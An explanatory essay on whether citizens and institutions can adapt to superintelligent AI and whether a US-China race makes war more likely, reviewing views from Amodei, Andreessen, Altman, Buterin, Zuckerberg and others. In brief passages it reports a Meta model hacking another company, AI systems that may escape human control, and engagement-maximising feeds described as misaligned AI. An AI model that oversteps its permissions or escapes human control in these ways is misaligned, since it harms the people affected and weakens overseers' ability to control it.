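# Can citizens and governments adapt to superintelligent AI, and does competition over it make war more likely?

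## What are the two questions, and why are they asked together?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built it, but the leading AI companies aim to automate AI research, which could bring it much closer. As a share of the US economy, they are investing more than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anyone who expects superintelligence to turn out well has two questions to answer: whether ordinary people and their institutions could adjust to it and share in the benefits, and whether the contest to build it first could start a war.

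Dean W. Ball, a writer on technology policy, asked both questions in *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in Arena Magazine in January 2025. He was replying to "Machines of Loving Grace," an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei hoped that AI would give the United States and its allies lasting supremacy. Ball asked how they would achieve it and whether the process would "itself provoke a war." He also asked what he thought was perhaps the most important question, how average people, who do not follow AI and merely want "life, liberty, and property," would contend with a superintelligent entity.

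Ball is not opposed to AI. He later co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), was to start at OpenAI on July 6, 2026. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. His essay leaves both questions open. On war, he asks how China and the rest of the world would react to an explicit American plan for dominance through AI, and whether the plan would work before somebody had built new weapons and perhaps changed how the Pentagon buys them. On citizens, he turns to the state of American institutions.

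### How capable, and how soon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single system would count if it could draft a lease, fix a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment as well as a competent professional, and could handle most other mental work too.

Superintelligence lies well beyond that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Breadth is part of the definition: the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), require a system to be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One that outdid the best mathematicians, the best drug designers and the best military planners, and nearly everyone else at their own work,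 would qualify. One that beat every mathematician and could do little else would not. The difference matters for adaptation, since Chan and colleagues think that narrow superhuman skill could arrive long before the general kind and give society more time. (American officials have used "super intelligence," or SI, more loosely since 2026, for advanced AI in general.)

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI takes over part of the work of AI researchers, which has the same effect as hiring more and faster researchers. This produces better AI, which takes over more of the work. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which AI does all of the research, the returns to research effort stay at the levels past data suggest, and no other bottleneck slows progress. Progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and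 a half, so advances that now take a year would take about five weeks. They call the evidence preliminary, and any of these assumptions could be wrong.

By late 2026 AI had taken on a large part of this work, though the best systems remained uneven. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that they could write and debug software, analyze scientific material and help people plan multi-step operations. According to Chan and colleagues, they could do AI research tasks that take an expert hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could only do tasks that take seconds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the newest figures. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged as of November, and in August it "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's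 research organization used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. These are the companies' own counts, and they measure activity rather than progress. An outside check on the speed of progress by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its internal AI systems had probably contributed. People still set the broad research directions and made the consequential decisions about release. Forecasts ranged from months to decades. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026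 Timelines Update* (2026), made its timelines slightly shorter, and its November update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All." Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. The gap between these forecasts somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the survey predates most of the evidence above and "nearly all tasks" is a much higher bar than software engineering.

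### What it would mean to adapt

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use by firms, governments and people. A company may finish an AI system that reads X-rays this year, but diffusion takes longer because hospitals have to buy the system and radiologists have to learn when to trust it.

Adaptation means changes in society that reduce the harm, or raise the benefit, from a given level of AI capability and use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares it to climate policy, where cutting emissions tackles the cause and adaptation limits the damage from the warming that still happens. The paper also gives the example of British roads, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell. It credits part of the drop in deaths to speed limits and safety campaigns, which left cars in use. A law that stopped a company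 from releasing a dangerous model would not be adaptation, because it would change which AI is available to the public without changing society.

"Adapt" can mean three things, and a society could manage one while failing at another. One is gaining the benefits of AI. A drug that AI helped design can't help a patient until a regulator approves it, a factory makes it and somebody pays for it. Bernardi and colleagues accept that adaptation includes seizing such opportunities, but they write about harm instead.

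They focus on adaptation in the sense of withstanding harm, and they group responses by when society steps in. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into giving up secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private (avoidance). It can train employees to spot the emails and flag suspicious ones automatically (defense). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the servers can make the stolen material less useful (remedy). All of this takes time to set up, and some defenses cannot speed up as much as the threats do. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture and ship a vaccine and inject it one recipient at a time.

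Adapting can also mean keeping a say in what happens. Bernardi and colleagues imagine, in a footnote, that people who lose their jobs to AI receive compensation larger than their old wages. These people would have adapted very well financially, but whether the payments continue depends on whether they retain any influence over those who pay. Chan and colleagues worry that automating key functions of the state could let someone seize or consolidate power with less human cooperation. People could also lose influence without a coup or a malicious actor, as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, a process called gradual disempowerment. Ball comes close to the subject at the end of the Arena Magazine essay, where he asks whether people want machines to "watch over" them at all.

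The three aims can conflict. Releasing a capable model early lets people benefit from it sooner but leaves less time to prepare for its misuse. A government that lets AI decide benefit claims may serve applicants faster but leave them with no official to persuade. So a prediction that "society will adapt" is hard to judge until its author specifies which kind of adaptation they mean.

### What rivals fear

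An AI race is a competition, here mainly between the United States and China, in which each side speeds up for fear that the other will get ahead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government set up a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It would be a full race if China responded with a crash program of its own and the US then enlarged its program in turn. Rendall and colleagues, who quote the recommendation, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The phrase "the AI race" therefore partly describes the present and partly predicts the future, and the prediction could help bring the race about.

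Such a race is frightening because one country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Suppose one country's AI could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher belonging to its adversaries. Those adversaries could no longer count on striking back after an attack, so their nuclear weapons would stop protecting them. Strategists disagree about whether any AI could do this.

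A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state would be attacking preventively if it bombed a rival's data centers today because the models in training there might give the rival an unbeatable lead in two years. If it bombed missiles that it believed were about to launch, it would be pre-empting, which has a different justification. Writers on AI often blur the two. For example, Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a rival's intelligence explosion could lead states to take "preemptive action," but much of what they have in mind is preventive.

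### Why each question makes the other harder

Fear of a rival shortens the time that societies have to adapt. If a government believes that a three-month delay would give its adversary the lead, then a longer safety test, a consultation, or a law that has to pass through two chambers starts to look like a concession if it takes that long. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Some barriers are unnecessary, and removing them could help people benefit from AI. But a race gives officials a reason to dismiss as unnecessary some barriers that they would otherwise have kept. A race also makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down together, which is the most direct way of buying time. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion would leave less time for options such as coordinated slowing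 or forgoing certain capabilities altogether. Rivals who distrust each other would find it hard to coordinate even with time to spare.

Few governments would risk much to stop a rival from gaining a small advantage, but they might risk more if they thought superintelligent AI would let that rival dominate everyone else permanently. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar gamble to keep a rival from gaining such a lead. They also give reasons for doubt, including that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

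Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence have no motive to attack anyone over it, but they also have no motive to prepare their citizens for it. Convincing them would help with adaptation but might make the rivalry more dangerous. Belief could also cause harm if superintelligence is a long way off. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI: that the current excitement is a mirage, that AI will be a powerful but normal technology that spreads through institutions as electricity did, and that autonomous systems will emerge that may escape human control. Even if the first view turned out to be right, two governments convinced of the opposite could still drop their safeguards and alarm each other, because each would act on what it expects.

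Speed also connects the two questions. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence might develop slowly, which would let states and societies adjust as it came. A slow arrival would also give a country that had fallen behind more chances to catch up, and so less reason to gamble on an attack. Slow diffusion would delay new drugs for patients, but if new weapons must first pass through factories and procurement offices, a lead of a few months in AI may be worth little on the battlefield. In the Arena Magazine essay, Ball doubts that a country with abundant machine intelligence and dysfunctional institutions would remain a superpower for long. If he is right, the rivals are competing in large part over the ability to adapt, and having the best model matters less than talk of a race implies.

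The two questions are partly separate. A country with no rival could still let a few firms or officials take most of the gains and power. And since fear of a rival's future advantage is enough to motivate a preventive attack, a war could begin because states expect superintelligence, before it exists and citizens have to adapt to it.

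## What do optimists and accelerationists expect, and why?

Ball was replying to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), one of the most concrete accounts of AI going well. Amodei leaves aside when powerful AI will arrive and considers what could happen in the five to ten years after it does. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything online that a remote worker can, and can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." It lies somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Each copy is better than the best people, though perhaps not by much, and a lot of the advantage comes from numbers and speed.

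### How much more intelligence would help

Amodei thinks extra intelligence can be of little use when something else is in short supply, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He therefore asks of each problem what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much being smarter would help and how soon. He lists five limits on those returns. The outside world limits how fast work can go, since cells, for example, can take weeks to grow. Data can be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. Laws, habits and politics also slow progress, and Amodei thinks they have held back useful technologies such as nuclear power. The fifth limit is physical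 law, the only one he treats as absolute. He expects AI to find ways around the others over time, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

He expects the most from biology. He claims that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that these discoveries depend on talent, because a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often without much money. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes in general. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so separate teams could work on many of them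 at once. He therefore guesses that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as often, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The whole forecast depends on the factor of ten, which is a guess, though one from a former biologist. Some of his evidence also suggests that talent isn't always what is scarce. He says that a lack of support from other scientists delayed some discoveries for years, and he mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines. When someone already has the idea but can't get backing for it, a million AI biologists would help only if they could run the experiments without first persuading the people who control the labs and the money.

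He thinks cancer deaths and cases could fall by 95% or more, most mental illness could become curable, and people could live to about 150. He also thinks perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less confident about economic growth, which depends more on how people behave, and calls 20% annual growth in developing economies his "dream scenario."

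Ball finds the science plausible but doubts that the political system will adapt to it. In Arena Magazine he asks how the US Food and Drug Administration would handle a drug customized for a single patient, which could not go through an ordinary clinical trial. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system. Ball replies that people have had creative ideas for fixing such systems for decades but have lacked the political will to carry them out. Amodei makes a better point elsewhere in his essay, which is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure the effect. Treatments that work very well are approved much faster, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. This would help with drugs that have a large effect on many patients, but it doesn't solve the problem of testing a drug made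 for a single patient.

Amodei assumes that most ordinary people will accept what AI offers, though he worries that those who opt out, as some do with vaccines, could fall further behind. He thinks people usually end up adopting a useful technology if the choice is theirs alone, and that the technologies society really blocks tend to be those it decides on collectively. In a footnote, he says the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence." In another, he assumes that AI's ability to build better AI will matter less than one might imagine, because experiments and institutions will still slow things down. If an intelligence explosion turned out stronger than he assumes, change could come faster than he thinks society can absorb.

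### A lasting lead for democracies

Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI inherently favors democracy and peace. It could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, for example. So he proposes an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of AI hardware, builds up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition than by fighting a superior foe. He hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991," in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

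This plan made Ball ask about war. He also points out that both friends and enemies can often replicate the best models quickly, so a lead in models may not last long enough for anyone to turn it into weapons. Amodei thinks even a temporary lead could be enough if the coalition used it to win over the rest of the world, but he says this would take "extraordinarily wise decisions."

Amodei has always written about risks, but his emphasis has since changed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 companion essay on the risks, keeps the same definition of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he warned of "almost unimaginable power" and found it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were ready for it. In September he called on the industry to slow down, although "scaling quickly" had been part of the 2024 plan.

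### The accelerationist case

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the investment firm a16z, argues for accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development." He reasons that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since developed societies are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. He trusts markets to spread the gains, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value while the rest goes to everyone else.

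Andreessen thus assumes that ordinary people will adjust through the market, by moving to new jobs and buying cheaper goods. He opposes a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals." Three centuries of rising living standards support his view. But Nordhaus's figure describes past technologies, which needed human workers, and an average doesn't show who goes without. Andreessen replies that even someone who is best at everything will buy most things from others. That may be true, but it doesn't determine how much those others would earn.

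Meyer (2023) criticizes Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as both political and utopian, despite Andreessen's denials. A writer for 404 Media objected that Andreessen was fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. The second criticism is more damaging, because someone can welcome vaccines, nuclear power and nearly every other invention and still think that superintelligence is an exception, and a general defense of technology doesn't address that view.

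Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that, according to ForkLog, recognizes the benefits of technological progress and wants more of it sooner. Andreessen put two of its pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, at the top of his list of "patron saints." The first belongs to Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Verdon and a critic debate whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

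### What would a year's delay cost?

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the preventable deaths "a form of murder." He gives no figures. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every year, many people die of things that advanced AI could prevent.
2. If AI arrives a year later, so does the prevention.
3. So a year's delay costs as many lives as AI would save in a year.
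4. The delay would not save more lives than that in some other way.
5. So nobody should delay AI.

Andreessen argues for the first three but hardly discusses the fourth, which is the decisive one. He treats "existential risk" as one of several names for a campaign against technology, but to make the argument he would need to say how likely a catastrophe is.

Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on how much the delay reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths in its first year, 20 million in its second, and 30 million a year from then on. A year's delay would change the number of deaths prevented over the first four years from 10, 20, 30 and 30 million to 0, 10, 20 and 30 million, a total loss of 30 million lives. Now suppose that AI might also kill everyone, and that a year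 of extra safety work would cut the chance of this by one percentage point. That would save an expected 80 million lives, more than the delay would lose. The break-even reduction in risk is 30 million divided by 8 billion, or just under 0.4 percentage points.

Someone who thinks the total risk is one in a thousand should therefore reject the delay, since removing all of the risk would save only 8 million lives in expectation. Someone who thinks it is 10% should accept the delay if it would remove even a twenty-fifth of that risk. Other assumptions also move the break-even point a long way:

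| Assumption changed | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million lives | 0.38 percentage points |
| Regulators and factories are the main bottleneck, so the delay holds up only a fifth of the benefits | 6 million lives | 0.08 points |
| AI would also end a 0.1% yearly chance of some other disaster that kills everyone | 38 million lives | 0.48 points |
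| The AI catastrophe would kill one person in ten | 30 million lives | 3.75 points |
| 72 billion future people, who would never be born after a catastrophe, count equally | 30 million lives | 0.04 points |

The very long lifespans Amodei describes change less than one might expect. They make each early death a greater loss, but the victims of a catastrophe would lose those long lives too.

All of this assumes that the year makes AI safer, which it might not. If the delay has a 10% chance of cutting the risk by three percentage points and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected gain is 24 million lives, too few to justify it. If the chance is 20%, the gain is 48 million and the delay is worth it. If a less careful rival used the year to take the lead, more people could die both from waiting longer for treatments and from less safe AI. So a person who cares about the sick as much as Andreessen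 does could still favor a delay, depending on what developers would do with the time and whether their rivals would stop too.

Beliefs about how capable AI will be affect estimates of both its dangers and its benefits. Ball observes that accelerationists tend to expect AI to be less capable in the near term than the people who fear it do. But an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to cure most diseases, in which case a year's delay would do less harm.

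The argument is strongest against delaying a single finished cure. Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. A bad vaccine harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop giving it. With a system that can do almost anything, it is harder to be sure that the harm would be limited to its users or that people could stop using it.

### Altman: people will get used to it

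Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects rapid change to feel fairly ordinary. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he points out that people who were amazed when AI wrote a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a novel. He thinks people "are capable of adapting to almost anything." He expects whole classes of jobs to go away, but he also expects the world to get richer so quickly that people can consider policies that were never possible before. He thinks a new social contract will develop gradually.

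Unlike Andreessen, he says developers should first solve the alignment problem, which means being able to guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Much of Altman's evidence is that people stop being surprised by AI, but someone can get used to a chatbot in a week and still need years to replace a lost career. Altman's historical example is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, which took generations, whereas he imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. He could reply that no earlier society had so much new wealth to spend on helping people through the change. That is a good reply if governments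 collect the money and spend it well, but Altman mentions "good governance" only once, in brackets.

### Buterin: build the defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen with an essay titled "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). He agrees that most technology leaves people better off and that delay can do great harm, but he wants some technologies to advance faster than others. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. For example, better air filters protect an office against a new virus no matter who made the virus, and they work without anyone monitoring the public. Buterin distrusts much of what both accelerationists and their opponents propose, and he objects to plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (Unchained).

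He assumes ordinary people can withstand a lot if they get the right tools early enough. He is less sure they would stay in charge of a superintelligence. Science fiction often shows such machines obeying humans, which he calls "an incredibly unstable balance," according to ForkLog.

Critics reply that Buterin's reassuring examples, such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer, are problems that people fixed after years of damage, and that people might not get a second chance with a superintelligence. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considers the possibility that it could arrive soon. He would start with legal liability and, if convinced that the world needed something stronger, choose a "soft pause," which Bitcoinist describes. The most powerful AI computers would contain chips that need weekly signatures from several international bodies, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90–99%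 for a year or two. This would answer the critics if it worked, but rival governments would have to agree to it, and the signatories would hold much of the concentrated power that Buterin distrusts.

### Zuckerberg: give it to everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, would spread power by giving people superintelligence itself. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about hackers and businesses, and concludes that safety comes from a "balance of power" among many people whose AI agents check each other.

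He accepts that people "will have to adapt, and this will be challenging." His solution is the same product, a personal agent that is superb at teaching new skills. He opposes delay because he thinks holding up American models by even a month could put American leadership at risk. He would give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it could protect critical systems without delaying the release. He concedes that American labs might sometimes have a large enough lead to take more time.

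Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power." A person whose agent runs on Meta's computers depends on Meta. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that Zuckerberg published the essay days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. He promises a private mode that Meta cannot see into, and a board with the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was also opening the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer, which lets people run it on their own machines. Zuckerberg's commitment to open models has wavered. In 2024 he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future," according to Fortune (2025), but his 2026 promise to "resume releasing some open source models" implies that Meta had stopped.

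The lawyer example also assumes that attack and defense are evenly matched, as they are for two lawyers under the same rules, but a vaccine can't spread as fast as a virus. Zuckerberg replies that biological attacks have been possible for decades and have rarely become a significant problem. He would control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He would also change course if harmful cases began to emerge, which is reasonable as long as the first one does little damage.

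His argument about alignment is weaker. In the Meta essay he reasons that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinize these agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals. Altman's essay contains a counterexample in social media feeds. Billions of people use them, many on Meta's apps, but Altman calls their algorithms misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term preferences.

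Zuckerberg raises the hardest problem for his own theory. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If it ran on a tenth of the world's computing power, it would have about 11 times the effective power of everyone else combined. He wants companies to commit most of their computing power to people's own goals, but in this example people would be outmatched even if the other nine-tenths were all serving them. His remaining hope is that several labs will reach self-improvement at around the same time. That would require a close race, which is also why he thinks America cannot spare a month.

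## Would change come faster than institutions can respond?

Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and he thought society could hardly absorb change any faster than that. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, technology as a whole will more likely than not advance by a century in a decade, unless the world agrees to slow down.

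At ten times the usual pace of technological change, a four-year term of office would contain forty years of change. If the inventions of the forty years after January 1985 had arrived ten times as fast, a US president who took office that month would have seen the World Wide Web open to the public about eight months into the term. The first iPhone would have gone on sale about five months after the midterm elections, and ChatGPT would have come out in the week of the next presidential election. If Congress needed three years to pass a law about a new device, thirty years' worth of inventions would arrive in the meantime.

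MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same speed-up to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would then last 31 hours and leave President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Faster technological change would matter less if people and institutions sped up equally, but they would lag. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advanced normally but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed schedules would cause part of the lag. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times today's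 pace, a 15-day notice period would contain as much change as five months does now. AI advisers might help officials a lot, but a cabinet would still have to read the advice and agree on what to do.

### Where the century comes from

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before, a growth rate some 600 times that of human researchers. This has little effect on technology while AI does little of the research, but once its contribution matches that of humans, AI accounts for most of the growth in total research.

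More researchers don't produce proportionally more progress, because they duplicate each other's work and because the easiest ideas go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic formula for this:

$$g = \alpha S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of technology, $S$ is total research effort, $A$ is the current level of technology, and $\alpha$ is a constant. For technology to start growing ten times as fast immediately, $S$ has to jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. The difficulty of finding new ideas then rises ten times as fast, so $S$ also has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or by a factor of about 29 over ten years. Together, these require research effort to increase roughly 620-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement, but AI research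 effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

Research also needs equipment and physical labor. If these make up 30% of the input and don't grow at all, the same formula requires about 7,000 times the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000, which is still far below ten million. But this version of the formula assumes that enough thought can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote, they try a harsher assumption, under which extra researchers eventually contribute almost nothing while they wait for results. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit that the case "no longer seems clear."

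MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, like Amodei's, depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments. They expect AI to reuse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best experiments. This seems plausible for materials and software, where simulations take few resources. It is less convincing for drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

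The century of progress they forecast is also an average across fields. They say it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics moved fast enough. A government would have much less to respond to in a century of progress in mathematics than in a century of new weapons and medicines, so even if the forecast is right, we can't tell from it how much institutions would have to handle.

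The most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, in which progress heads toward infinity by a fixed date, looks less likely than some models imply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can happen only if the time AI systems take to build their successors shrinks rapidly toward zero. If each generation still needs weeks of training, progress could keep accelerating without reaching that point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about what would happen once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

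### Why it might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large changes. A commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to something like AGI over the next few decades.

Technological change involves three stages that people often lump together. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Application turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption happens when people and organizations use the products and change how they work. A breakthrough in invention may do nothing to speed up adoption.

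Invention is slow when researchers lack the right idea. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say there are many more unsolved research problems on the way to self-improving AI than they had realized. They also suspect that AI researchers are worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. Putting AI to use is also slow because, as Narayanan points out in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a model can do well on tests without being useful as a product. A program that books the right flight nine times out of ten would impress in a demonstration, but few travelers would let it buy their tickets.

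Two things limit the speed of adoption. People have to learn when a tool helps them, which tends to take time but is fairly predictable. Organizations and legislatures also have to change their structures and rules, which is much less predictable because many people have to agree. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the problems this causes have become obvious.

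*AI as Normal Technology* uses the electrification of factories as its main historical example. Inventors had built electric motors by the 1880s, but factories became more productive only in the 1920s, according to a summary of the paper. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners often replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which helped little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft, but this required new buildings, new jobs and managers who knew how to run them. Steam power also took decades to produce gains. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830,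 the IMF (2025) reports.

If AI had invented the electric motor ten years earlier, most of that forty-year wait would have remained. But unlike a motor, an AI system might also help redesign the factory by drawing the plans, ordering the parts and training the staff. This could shorten the wait a good deal, though an owner would still have to risk the money and a town would still have to approve the building.

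### How each side answers the other

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to overcome much of the resistance to change. If one country waived permits while most others kept their slow permit processes, it could soon have most of the world's industry. In their example, a robot replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. The robot can work about five times as many hours, so it does $250,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in under six months, and the owner can use the profit to buy more. But they describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person," so the calculation applies only after a lot of progress. The price of the work would also fall as the number of robots grew.

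Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would make AI superintelligent, because improving a system's design doesn't remove obstacles outside the system. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, considers self-improvement central to the disagreement and was surprised that they barely discussed it. They replied in the 2025 guide that he was mostly talking past them. But they also wrote in a footnote that their "whole thesis might be wrong," and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

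Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, still defended the framework and explained why he was "not losing sleep" over self-improvement. According to the keynote's summary, he called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, which he said recursive self-improvement, for example, might cause. A month later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the industry had not fully achieved recursive self-improvement, although parts of the loop were beginning to appear. The exception in Narayanan's argument is the event that MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare for.

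The two sides are also partly describing different things. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society can shape them at that point. This argument fits most benefits, which require many hospitals, schools and firms to adopt the technology, better than it fits dangers that require only one adopter. A company can use a model internally to build the next one, and a hacker can use AI without waiting for an organization to change how it works. A society could therefore be slow to gain from AI and still have very little time to protect itself.

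### What has happened so far

Adoption in 2025 and 2026 looks more like the slow case. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by about 2031. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, so this could happen sooner. But a firm can report using AI without having changed much about how it works.

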